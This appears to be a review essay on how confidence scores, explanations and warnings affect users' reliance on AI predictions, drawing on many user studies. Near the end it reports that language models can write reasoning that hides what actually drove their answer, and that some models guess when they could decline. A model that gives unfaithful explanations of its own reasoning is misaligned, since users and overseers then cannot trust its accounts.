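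Real gaps between confidence and accuracy can be much larger. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the language model GPT-4.1 placed pieces in a puzzle it was solving with a partner. It was right 53% of the time with an average confidence of 97%, and its expected calibration error was 44 points. A common repair is to divide the model's raw scores by a constant called the *temperature*, which was 16.5 here. In a choice between two options, that would lower a confidence of 97% to about 55%. But it wouldn't change which outputs have the higher scores. For a random pair of one right and one wrong placement, GPT-4.1's original score was higher for the right one only 64% of the time.

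### Why scores fail on unfamiliar inputs

A calibration check is valid only for the mix of cases it tested. Suppose 100 loans in the test have a score of 80%. Eighty are to salaried people, and the model is right about 72 of them (90%). The other 20 are to self-employed people, and it is right about 8 of them (40%). The total is 80 out of 100, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. If the bank then opens a branch where half of the applicants with that score are self-employed, the model will be right about only 65% of them, but the screen will still show 80%.

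The score may also be wrong for inputs unlike those in the training data. In a simple linear classifier, each attribute changes the log-odds in proportion to its value, so confidence can keep rising as an input moves further outside the range of the training data. If an income $60,000 above average adds 2 to log-odds that start at zero, the model's confidence is 88%. An income $240,000 above average adds 8, which gives more than 99.9%, even if no applicant in the training data earned that much.

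Behzad and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the probabilities from many decision trees. Each tree sorts people into groups based on their characteristics. Its probability that a person has a given income is the share of training cases in that person's group with that income. Everyone is placed in some group, including people who have little in common with its members. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty could in principle flag such people, but these estimates are hard to check.

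### Whether users notice a wrong score

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. People alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI's accuracy was fixed at 70%, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

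In the first experiment, 126 people practised on 10 photographs without learning the right answers, then judged 30 more. In the second, the researchers told another 126 people during practice whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and showed them the right answers.

| | Underconfident (60%) | Matched (70%) | Overconfident (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | | | |
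| Noticed the mismatch | 29% | | 26% |
| Adopted the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| **With help** | | | |
| Noticed the mismatch | 76% | | 74% |
| Adopted the AI's advice | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, most people thought a wrong score was appropriate. Their trust ratings were about the same in all three groups, but they followed the advice more when the scores were higher. When the scores were 10 points too high or too low, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points.

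With help, most people noticed the problem but gained almost nothing from knowing about it. People with the overconfident AI adopted its advice much less often than people with the matched AI, although the two systems were equally accurate. People who knew their AI was underconfident still followed its advice too rarely. Both groups trusted the AI's predictions less than the matched group did. Participants seem to have treated a wrong score as a sign of a bad system instead of adjusting for the error.

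The warning may have contributed to this. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that is 90% confident and 70% accurate, a gap twice as large as the real one. The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker evidence than the comparisons within each, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one or the other.

Li and colleagues also report that, when participants had no help, "misuse" rose from 28% with the matched AI to 41% with the overconfident one, and "disuse" rose from 73% to 83% with the underconfident one. These figures make sense if misuse is the share of adopted advice that was wrong and disuse is the share of rejected advice that was right. They can't follow the usual definitions, which are the share of wrong advice accepted and the share of right advice rejected, because participants who accepted 28% of wrong advice and 27% of right advice couldn't have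 adopted 57% of all advice.

People can learn to correct for an inaccurate confidence score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly named the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The two colours were equally common, so participants could rely only on the AI's confidence. They learned after each judgement whether they were right. The AI was right half the time.

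| AI's confidence | Judgements right, first 10 trials | Judgements right, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people handled scores that were too high or too low as well as they handled the standard ones. Reversed scores were much harder, and 44% of the people shown them never learned to use them.

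This is close to the best possible setting for learning. An ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from its confidence alone, and feedback was immediate. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether an applicant repays, and never finds out whether the applicants the bank rejected would have repaid.

### What a few confident errors do

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied what happens when a useful confidence score fails for a short time. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether the answer was right. The questions were about invented facts so that nobody could look up the answers.

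One group saw normal confidence scores throughout. A second group saw 10 normal questions, then five wrong answers with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more normal questions. The second group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first, and correctly judged whether an answer was right 78% of the time, compared with 89%. In a third group, the five unusual answers were right but had only 10–40% confidence, which did less damage. After the unusual questions, the third group earned about 4.2 cents per question and the second 4.0, compared with 5.2 in the first.

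The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. These figures leave out the first 18 questions:

| Confident errors | Total earned | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Right up to question 40 | Right after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
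| 9 | 118¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five confident errors by the AI, people's judgement had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but their bets hadn't. A single error had no clear effect on bets (p = 0.24). Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bets as a measure of trust, but participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, so the bets partly measure how sure people were that they could interpret its scores. Their caution may also have been reasonable, since they couldn't know that the confident errors were over.

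Li and Steyvers's model of learning suggests why confident errors do so much damage. It assumes that a user converts the AI's stated confidence $c$ into a perceived chance $v$ that the AI is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the user's general trust in the AI and $w$ is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each answer, the user updates both:

$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha(g-v),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha(g-v)\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

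where $g$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. (The full model has four learning rates per person.) Participants started with averages of about $b=0.60$ and $w=0.69$, so they took a score of 90% to mean 89%.

With a learning rate of 0.18, one error at 90% confidence makes the user read the next 90% score as 76%. The user would read that score as 87% after an error at 60% confidence, and as 84% after a right answer at 10% confidence. The error at 90% reduces both the user's general trust and their sensitivity to the score. The right answer at 10% also reduces sensitivity, but it raises general trust, which partly makes up for the loss.

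Mistrust also spread from one topic to the other. When the confident errors were all in maths questions or all in trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected topic and by 0.53 cents on the other. Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that calibration measures should account for how users react. Expected calibration error penalises 20 points of overconfidence and 20 points of underconfidence equally, although overconfidence reduces users' trust more.

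The study's "calibrated" questions show that a confidence score can be useful without being well calibrated. In the simulation, answers with more than 55% confidence were always right and answers with less than 45% were always wrong. That gives an expected calibration error of about 27 points, worse than the bank's model above. Yet someone who accepted every answer with at least 45% confidence would have been right 91% of the time, about as often as the participants who saw only normal questions. Those participants did well because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, a pattern that the five errors broke.

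### Following the label

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working without the AI solved about 26%.

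The researchers call a label calibrated if it shows high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The labels were calibrated on eight puzzles and reversed on seven others. The AI's help raised accuracy by 20 points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels.

Fregosi and colleagues report how often people went wrong as odds, which convert to these percentages:

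| | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | 12% | 7% | 32% |
| Stayed wrong despite right advice | 86% | 59% | 35% |

People followed advice with a high label and ignored advice with a low one. That is enough to explain the result, because wrong advice with a "miscalibrated" label is wrong advice with a high label. The researchers suggest that participants may have sensed when a label didn't fit, since they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the ratings depended much more on whether the label was high or low (2.48 against 1.87).

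This is also stricter than the usual idea of calibration. A perfectly calibrated system still gets one in five of its answers wrong at 80% confidence, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. That might be why people gave up right answers less often after a medium label than after a low one.

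Confidence scores can improve people's accuracy overall even when some of the scores are misleading. Behzad and colleagues asked participants to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000. An AI's predictions were wrong for eight of the 40, and four of those errors came with misleadingly high confidence. Participants who saw the predictions and confidence scores were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 79.0% for those who saw only the predictions and 78.0% for those who worked alone. The scores made participants more likely to follow the four overconfident errors and less likely to follow the other four.

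### Percentages, frequencies, words and plots

A well-calibrated confidence score can still mislead people who misread it. Li and Steyvers used a model to estimate that, before getting any feedback, their participants took a confidence of 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time, and would have taken 10% to mean 29%. People may find it hard to believe that a system would give an answer that it rates as unlikely to be right.

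Lai and Tan's results suggest that frequencies may prevent some misreading, but their experiment tested statements of overall accuracy, not scores for single cases.

Behzad and colleagues tested a related format, in which one group saw the AI's accuracy for similar people (such as 82.5%) next to its overall accuracy of 80%, instead of the model's confidence. The researchers identified similar people with a decision tree trained to predict where the model would make mistakes. The group that saw these accuracy figures was right 81.5% of the time, about the same as the group that saw confidence scores. The researchers conclude that these figures helped people calibrate their trust slightly better, but the differences weren't statistically significant. They also chose only cases where the model's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were on the same side of 80%, so the study mostly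 compared ways of presenting similar information.

Fregosi and colleagues described confidence in words because people interpret percentages differently. Even researchers differ, since 75% counts as high confidence in one study they cite and medium in another. Words leave room for the same disagreement, because the developer has to decide where "high" begins, and a user who doesn't know the cut-off can't tell whether "high" means 70% or 95%. Without the cut-off, nobody can check the label's calibration either.

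A plot can show more than a single number, such as how much a model's estimates vary, but users then have to interpret it.

### The pharmacists' plot

Pharmacists check that the pills in a bottle match the prescription. In a trial with 30 pharmacists, each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI that recommended accepting or rejecting each one. For half the pharmacists, the display also included a histogram of 50 predictions from the same neural network. The histogram showed a single green peak when the predictions agreed and a spread of colours when they didn't.

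Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, report that the plot significantly increased trust by the end of the trial. The evidence is thin, because the test was one-sided (p = 0.04) and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Average trust over the whole trial did not differ significantly, at 77 out of 100 with the plot and 70 without it.

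The plot also made trust change more from one bottle to the next. Trust fell further when the AI approved a wrong drug, perhaps because the plot had shown high certainty, as with the confident errors in the betting game. Trust also fell when the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, but rose in the group without the plot. Most of the plots for these bottles showed a wide spread, so pharmacists seem to have trusted the AI less for being unsure, even when it was right. Lim and Dey had seen the same reaction to their location and sound applications.

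*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) analysed accuracy in the same trial. Pharmacists working alone made the right decision 91.3% of the time, compared with 94.2% with the AI and 93.1% with the AI and the plot. Adding the plot to the AI did not raise overall accuracy, though it may have raised trust.

| What the AI did | Bottles per pharmacist | Right without AI | Right with AI | Right with AI and plot |
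|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the right drug | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Rejected the wrong drug | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Rejected the right drug | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Approved the wrong drug | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the plot protects patients when the AI approves a wrong drug. The evidence for this is the last row, where each group made only 30 decisions. The percentages correspond to 25 correct decisions with the plot and 23 without it.

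The first two rows are better evidence that the plot made pharmacists more cautious. With the plot, they caught 95% of all wrongly filled bottles, compared with 91% without it, but they also rejected 7.6% of correctly filled bottles instead of 4.6%. If 15 of every 1,000 prescriptions had the wrong drug, pharmacists using the plot would catch about 0.7 more errors per 1,000 prescriptions and reject about 29 more correct bottles. A pharmacy might accept that, because a second look takes little time and a wrong drug can be fatal. The real numbers would differ, since the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to about 80% to produce enough errors.

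It is unclear whether the plot saved time. Lester and colleagues found that pharmacists with the plot decided faster. But *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tracked eye movements in the same trial and found that these pharmacists spent longer looking at the pictures of the pills. The group with the plot was about seven years younger on average, which might have affected its speed. Some pharmacists thought the plot would be hard for colleagues who weren't comfortable with statistics.

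### Whether an explanation exposes a wrong score

An explanation shown beside a wrong uncertainty score could help a user notice the error, as in Tomsett and colleagues' camouflage example. It could also make the score more convincing to a user who can't judge the explanation.

Few experiments test this directly. Srinivasan and Thomason showed supporting explanations to people with low trust, and these were especially helpful when the AI's confidence was miscalibrated. So an explanation can lead people to accept a right answer they would otherwise dismiss. This doesn't show that an explanation would help people notice a wrong answer with a high confidence score, because these explanations always supported the AI's answer. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that showing them every time backfired because people saw too many misleading ones.

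In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the explanations of uncertainty could have shown users that the certainty percentages were useless, but the explanations made no significant difference to users' decisions.

Other experiments tested explanations of wrong answers without varying the confidence. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without experience of AI who saw a written explanation gave up their right answer in 73% of the cases where the AI was wrong. They switched only slightly more often (77%) when they were wrong and the AI was right. People with experience of AI were misled most often by bar charts (59%).

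*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found the opposite in a task where users could see the mistake. The AI proposed a path through a maze, and its wrong paths went through walls. People followed wrong advice less often when the explanation highlighted where the path crossed a wall than when it left out what happened after that point. This comparison had only 31 participants, but it suggests that an explanation can expose an error if it directs users to something they can check.

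Results in medicine are just as mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In some studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained wrong advice, which is the desired reaction.

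A high confidence score may also discourage people from reading the explanation. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, people reported less mental effort when the AI's confidence was high. Those cases may have been easier, but if people relax when they see a high score, they will check explanations less carefully when the AI is confident but wrong, which is when they most need them.

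Researchers could test whether explanations help people notice that a confidence score is wrong or make the AI's errors more convincing. They would show everyone the same wrong answers, randomly assigning each answer a high or low score and either no explanation, a plausible one, or one that points to the mistake. People should accept fewer of the high-scoring wrong answers with an explanation than without one if explanations expose wrong scores, and more if explanations make the errors more convincing. The experiment would also need right answers with the same combinations of scores and explanations, because otherwise an explanation that makes people reject everything would look like a success.

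Such a study would also need many more AI errors than the pharmacists saw. Researchers would need about 385 decisions on wrong answers in each condition to reliably detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong answers that people accept, and more if each person makes several of these decisions. The pharmacist trial had 30 decisions per group on wrong drugs that the AI had approved.

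## Whether users learn where an AI system fails

A user who knows which kinds of cases a system gets wrong can catch an error even when the confidence score is high. Users can act on a cue such as a confidence score without this knowledge. A loan officer who checks every prediction with a score below 60% may make good decisions for years and still be unable to say which applicants the model misjudges. If the score became inaccurate, the officer wouldn't know which predictions to check.

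*From Use to Oversight* (2026) cites a study of a collaborative game in which players' mental models of an AI had three components: its overall behaviour, its knowledge of various topics, and its behaviour on individual outputs. Users learn mainly about the AI's behaviour on individual outputs from a confidence score.

Knowing the general pattern of an AI's failures also lets people act before the AI does. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which researchers made the AI fail in specific situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood the flaw made better choices about when to use the AI. They could also lure enemies out of that corner so that the AI would work. A warning at the moment of failure would have come too late for that.

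### Three ways to measure a mental model

Researchers can ask users to predict the system's output for a new case, as Papantonis and Belle did in part of their nine-question test. But a user may know that a model will call a married manager a high earner without knowing whether the model is usually right in such cases.

A more direct test is to ask users to predict the system's errors. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people predicted an AI's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and earned more for closer estimates. But someone who correctly predicts that the AI will answer nine questions right may still be wrong about which nine.

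The strictest test is to remove the scores or explanations and see whether people still decide well. Researchers have to leave the AI's predictions on the screen. If they remove those too, they are testing what people learned about the task, such as what makes a house expensive, rather than what they learned about the AI.

### Simple and random error boundaries

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn an error boundary from experience, without scores or explanations. It defines the boundary as a function $f(x,h(x))$, which is true when the model's output $h(x)$ for the input $x$ is right. The user's mental model is a function $m(x')$, where $x'$ is what the user can see of the case, and it is true when the user expects the model to be right. A user overrelies where $m$ is true and $f$ is false, and underrelies where $m$ is false and $f$ is true. If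 the model's failures depend on something missing from $x'$, they will look random to the user.

Participants played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin classified each one as defective or not. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button to get the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so participants could score well only by learning when Marvin failed.

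On average, people got closer to the best possible score as they played. For one participant, the AI, Marvin, was wrong about every small circle. The participant first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust it on those too, and only later realised that colour didn't matter. Most of this participant's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

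People scored higher when a single pattern, such as "red and square", described Marvin's errors than when it took two patterns, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They also generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

Randomness in Marvin's errors also made the pattern harder to learn. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and was always right about the others, people's choices still improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on 15% of those that didn't, the share of people who chose correctly stayed close to half. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people find such boundaries hard to learn.

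The payoffs are another possible explanation. In the last condition, accepting Marvin's answer for an object outside the pattern earned an average of $0.85\times4-0.15\times16=1$ cent, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions, so a cautious player who had learned the pattern perfectly might still have pressed the button every time. People may also learn less easily than these results suggest. Each condition had 25 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless participants. This would also have excluded some who tried and failed.

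Real models can have complicated error boundaries. Behzad and colleagues used a decision tree to predict their income model's mistakes. The tree had 517 nodes, too many for anyone to memorise, and its predictions were right only 66% of the time. Bansal and colleagues therefore advise developers to prefer models whose errors are simple and predictable, even if those models are slightly less accurate, but they didn't test this trade-off with a trained model.

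What users have learned about a model's failures can also go out of date when developers update it. Suppose the old version handles 80 of 100 kinds of case and the new one handles 85, but the new version fails on 8 of the original 80. Users will accept errors on those 8 because they learned to trust the old version there, and they will keep checking 13 kinds that the new version now gets right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) cites evidence that such an update can make the person and the AI perform worse together even though the AI has improved.

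### First impressions

People may form an opinion of a system before they have seen a fair sample of its work. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 110 students. The students checked whether a kitchen's staff had followed rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they used pineapple. To do this, they searched 30 cooking videos with an AI that recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Half began with the rules that showed the AI's strengths and half with those that showed its weaknesses. Within each half, some students saw explanations and others didn't.

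Students who saw the AI's weaknesses early made fewer mistakes about the rules. But they underestimated its accuracy on what it recognised well, and they were no better than the other group at estimating its accuracy on what it recognised badly. Early errors seem to have made them wary of the AI in general. That wariness was enough for this task, because they could watch the videos themselves.

The students who saw the strengths first understood the AI more accurately by the end but made more mistakes along the way, possibly because they discovered the weaknesses late and answered the questionnaire only after seeing everything. A good score on a test of someone's mental model therefore doesn't guarantee that they used the system well.

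Nourani and colleagues also asked the students to predict whether the AI would match particular video frames to a search. The students were right 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions.

Larger experiments found much weaker effects of order. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026), 713 people had six seconds per image to confirm or move a box that a simulated AI had drawn to mark a face in a blurred photograph. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 images, with 60% of the boxes in the right place, but the errors came mostly early for one group, mostly late for another and evenly throughout for a third. The three groups gave almost identical ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness.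 The clearest effect was on difficult images with a misplaced box, where the early-error group agreed with the AI slightly less (their boxes had a 19% overlap with the AI's, against 24% in the other groups).

In the second experiment, the AI placed 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes correctly in the first session, depending on the group. The researchers then announced an update to the model and showed everyone the same second session. Agreement with the AI in that session was similar in all three groups (61–63%). Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations after the update. In the betting game, by contrast, trust recovered slowly after confident errors, but nobody had told those participants that the AI had changed.

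Pesenti and colleagues' participants could often see for themselves where the face was, and nobody asked them which kinds of image the AI got wrong. The results make a lasting effect on overall trust less likely, but the study didn't test Nourani and colleagues' finding that early errors led people to underestimate particular abilities.

Explanations may also reinforce mistaken beliefs. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had property experts estimate listing prices for German apartments. They found that explanations changed how much weight people gave to different facts, but that confirmation bias allowed misconceptions to persist and even accumulate. These misconceptions concerned the subject matter, such as what affects an apartment's price, rather than where the AI fails.

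### Telling users about strengths and weaknesses

Developers can tell users where an AI system fails instead of leaving them to find the pattern. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes "behavior descriptions", which tell users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Behzad and colleagues hoped similar information would help people understand their income model. They split 272 participants into five groups and gave them feedback after each profile they judged.

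The researchers feared that showing the decision tree would overwhelm people, so they showed one group only the AI's accuracy for similar people, without explaining what made those people similar. This helped the group judge how far to trust one prediction but didn't show which kinds of people the model misjudged. The table gives the odds of following the AI for this group and for the group that saw confidence scores, each divided by the odds for people who saw only the AI's prediction. A figure above 1 means that the group followed the AI more than those people did.

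| | Confidence score | Accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| AI wrong, number misleadingly high | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| AI wrong, number suitably low | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Because the number was misleading for half of the AI's errors, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they followed wrong advice overall. They also didn't differ significantly in how well they said they understood the AI, but the researchers never removed the numbers to test what people had learned.

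Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught people patterns in a language model's failures. The teaching helped them anticipate when the model was likely to be wrong, but it did not make the people and the model together more accurate. The two results are compatible because someone who expects an error still has to find the right answer. Stringham and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how well people anticipate errors, and that teaching also depends on better methods for finding failure patterns automatically.

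### Disclosing the limits of a skin-lesion model

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 418 people in the UK without special training. Each participant looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions, shown with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score that showed how similar the case was to the training data, and a map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy over the 15 cases could earn a bonus.

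Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. One had no example predictions, and three had confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. The fifth had one of each and also disclosed a limitation by showing that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could change the prediction a lot.

The researchers expected this disclosure to calibrate trust best, and they consider this partly confirmed. However, average trust in the predictions was higher with the disclosure (0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with no examples (0.67). Because those two groups also differed in whether they saw examples, a fairer comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of example but no limitation. Their trust averaged about 0.71, which was not significantly different from 0.73, so the experiment doesn't show that disclosing the limitation changed people's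 trust.

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, although they couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time. One likely reason is that participants never learned which lesions were malignant, so they didn't find out when a prediction was wrong. Marvin's users, by contrast, lost money whenever they accepted a wrong answer. A patient who uses a skin-checking app at home may not find out about its errors either.

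The researchers also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. They divided the cases into five sets with different numbers of AI errors, and measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and a measure of the AI's performance on that person's set. For the trust ratings, the set explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introduction added about 3%. But the set would explain much of this variation even if people ignored the AI's performance. If two people ignore it and both give a rating of 70%, but the AI is correct on 70% of one person's cases and 50% of the other's, their distances are 0 and 20 points. The set explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is a better guide to how much people responded to what they saw.

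### Warning people about health chatbots

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, ran a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults on warnings about using general-purpose chatbots for health information. A baseline group of 116 saw only the usual disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 read cards that each described a risk, gave an example health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Some read about general risks of language models and others about risks specific to health. Half of the conditions also included cards on how the models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities.

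Everyone then read the same five conversations, which covered a medical question, depressive feelings, loneliness, living with arthritis and healthy eating. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 2.73 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 in the baseline group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations ($d=-0.45$). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones ($d=-0.26$). Explaining how the models work had no significant effect on trust ($p=0.071$) or confidence.

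The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, not a significant difference. In their comments, many people said to verify important information, but rarely said what they would verify or how.

All of these outcomes are self-reported. Nobody had to accept or reject an answer that might be wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the lower trust was better calibrated. In the baseline group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most certain about when to rely on them. Losing some confidence might be an improvement for them, so unchanged confidence is not necessarily a failure. Zhou and colleagues found that the cards brought less knowledgeable people's trust closer to that of people who knew more, although they measured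 this knowledge with only two questions.

### Selective trust or less trust

A warning about an AI system can make people distrust the answers that are likely to be wrong, or it can make them distrust all of its answers. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about diet and 50 of 100 about drug doses. Without a warning, a user acts on a random 80% of its answers. After a general warning, the user acts on 60% of them, whatever the subject. After a warning specifically about doses, the user still acts on 80% of the diet answers but only 20% of the dose answers.

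| | Acts on right answers | Acts on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 112 of 140 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| General warning | 84 of 140 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Warning about doses | 82 of 140 (59%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

The user loses about the same number of right answers with either warning, but the specific one prevents many more mistakes. A questionnaire about overall trust could show a similar drop after either.

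The cards in Zhou and colleagues' study may have made people more cautious about some uses of chatbots than others. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and a search engine for each of the five purposes. The cards significantly reduced the preference for chatbots for medical questions ($d=-0.29$) and for help with a condition such as arthritis ($d=-0.30$), but not for companionship ($d=-0.07$) or healthy living ($d=-0.11$). The researchers didn't test whether these effects differed from one another, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Nobody measured how well the chatbots performed for each purpose, so it is also unclear whether people became more cautious about the right uses. For example, companionship could carry risks for lonely people that the cards failed to convey.

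In Nourani and colleagues' study, the students who saw the AI's weaknesses first seem to have trusted it less overall rather than more selectively, since they underestimated its strengths and judged its weaknesses no better. Stringham and colleagues' participants became more selective in what they expected, but this didn't make their decisions more accurate.

A long-term study could show whether warnings teach users where a system fails or only lower their trust in it. Researchers would need a system with a known weakness in a subject where mistakes do little harm, such as a shopping assistant that is reliable about prices but often wrong about returns policies. They would randomly assign users to see a generic disclaimer, a general warning, a description of the weakness, or a flag on each answer about returns. For several months, they would record how often users acted on right and wrong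 answers about each subject and how often users checked the shop's page. If a warning only lowers trust, users would check both prices and returns policies more often.

After a few months, the researchers would remove the warnings and flags for half of each group. People who had learned where the assistant fails would keep checking returns policies, while those who had only responded to the flags would stop. Finally, the researchers would fix the weakness and tell only some of the users. If those who weren't told kept checking every returns policy, the original warning would now be causing underreliance.

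## Whether language models' reasoning and uncertainty cues help users spot errors

A general warning about a chatbot applies to all its answers, but a language model can also generate cues that vary by answer, such as an explanation of its reasoning, a statement of how sure it is, or a list of sources. In principle, this makes the 2020 proposal easy to carry out, because the model that writes the answer can also supply the explanation and the uncertainty, but it does not follow that users can make use of these cues.

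### What changes with language models

Software computes a SHAP chart from a model by a fixed procedure, but a language model writes an explanation the same way it writes an answer, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes how it reached that answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). This biased the models towards (A), but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and didn't mention the pattern. Users may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite an experiment in which people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. Many users don't see the reasoning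 trace itself, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it.

A language model's answer can also contain many claims, whereas a loan prediction contains only one. Suppose an answer about a medicine contains 20 factual claims, and each has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. The system could accurately report 95% confidence in each claim or 36% confidence in the whole answer, but the user couldn't tell from either number which claim to check.

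Finally, a language model can decline to answer, which is the plainest uncertainty cue. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

This rate affects how many errors users encounter. For example, two hypothetical models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 40 questions and declines the rest, 24 of its 84 answers (29%) are wrong. If the second guesses wrongly on only 5% of those 40, 2 of its 62 answers (3%) are wrong. Users of the first model have far more errors to catch and need other cues to catch them.

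### How wording affects users' confidence

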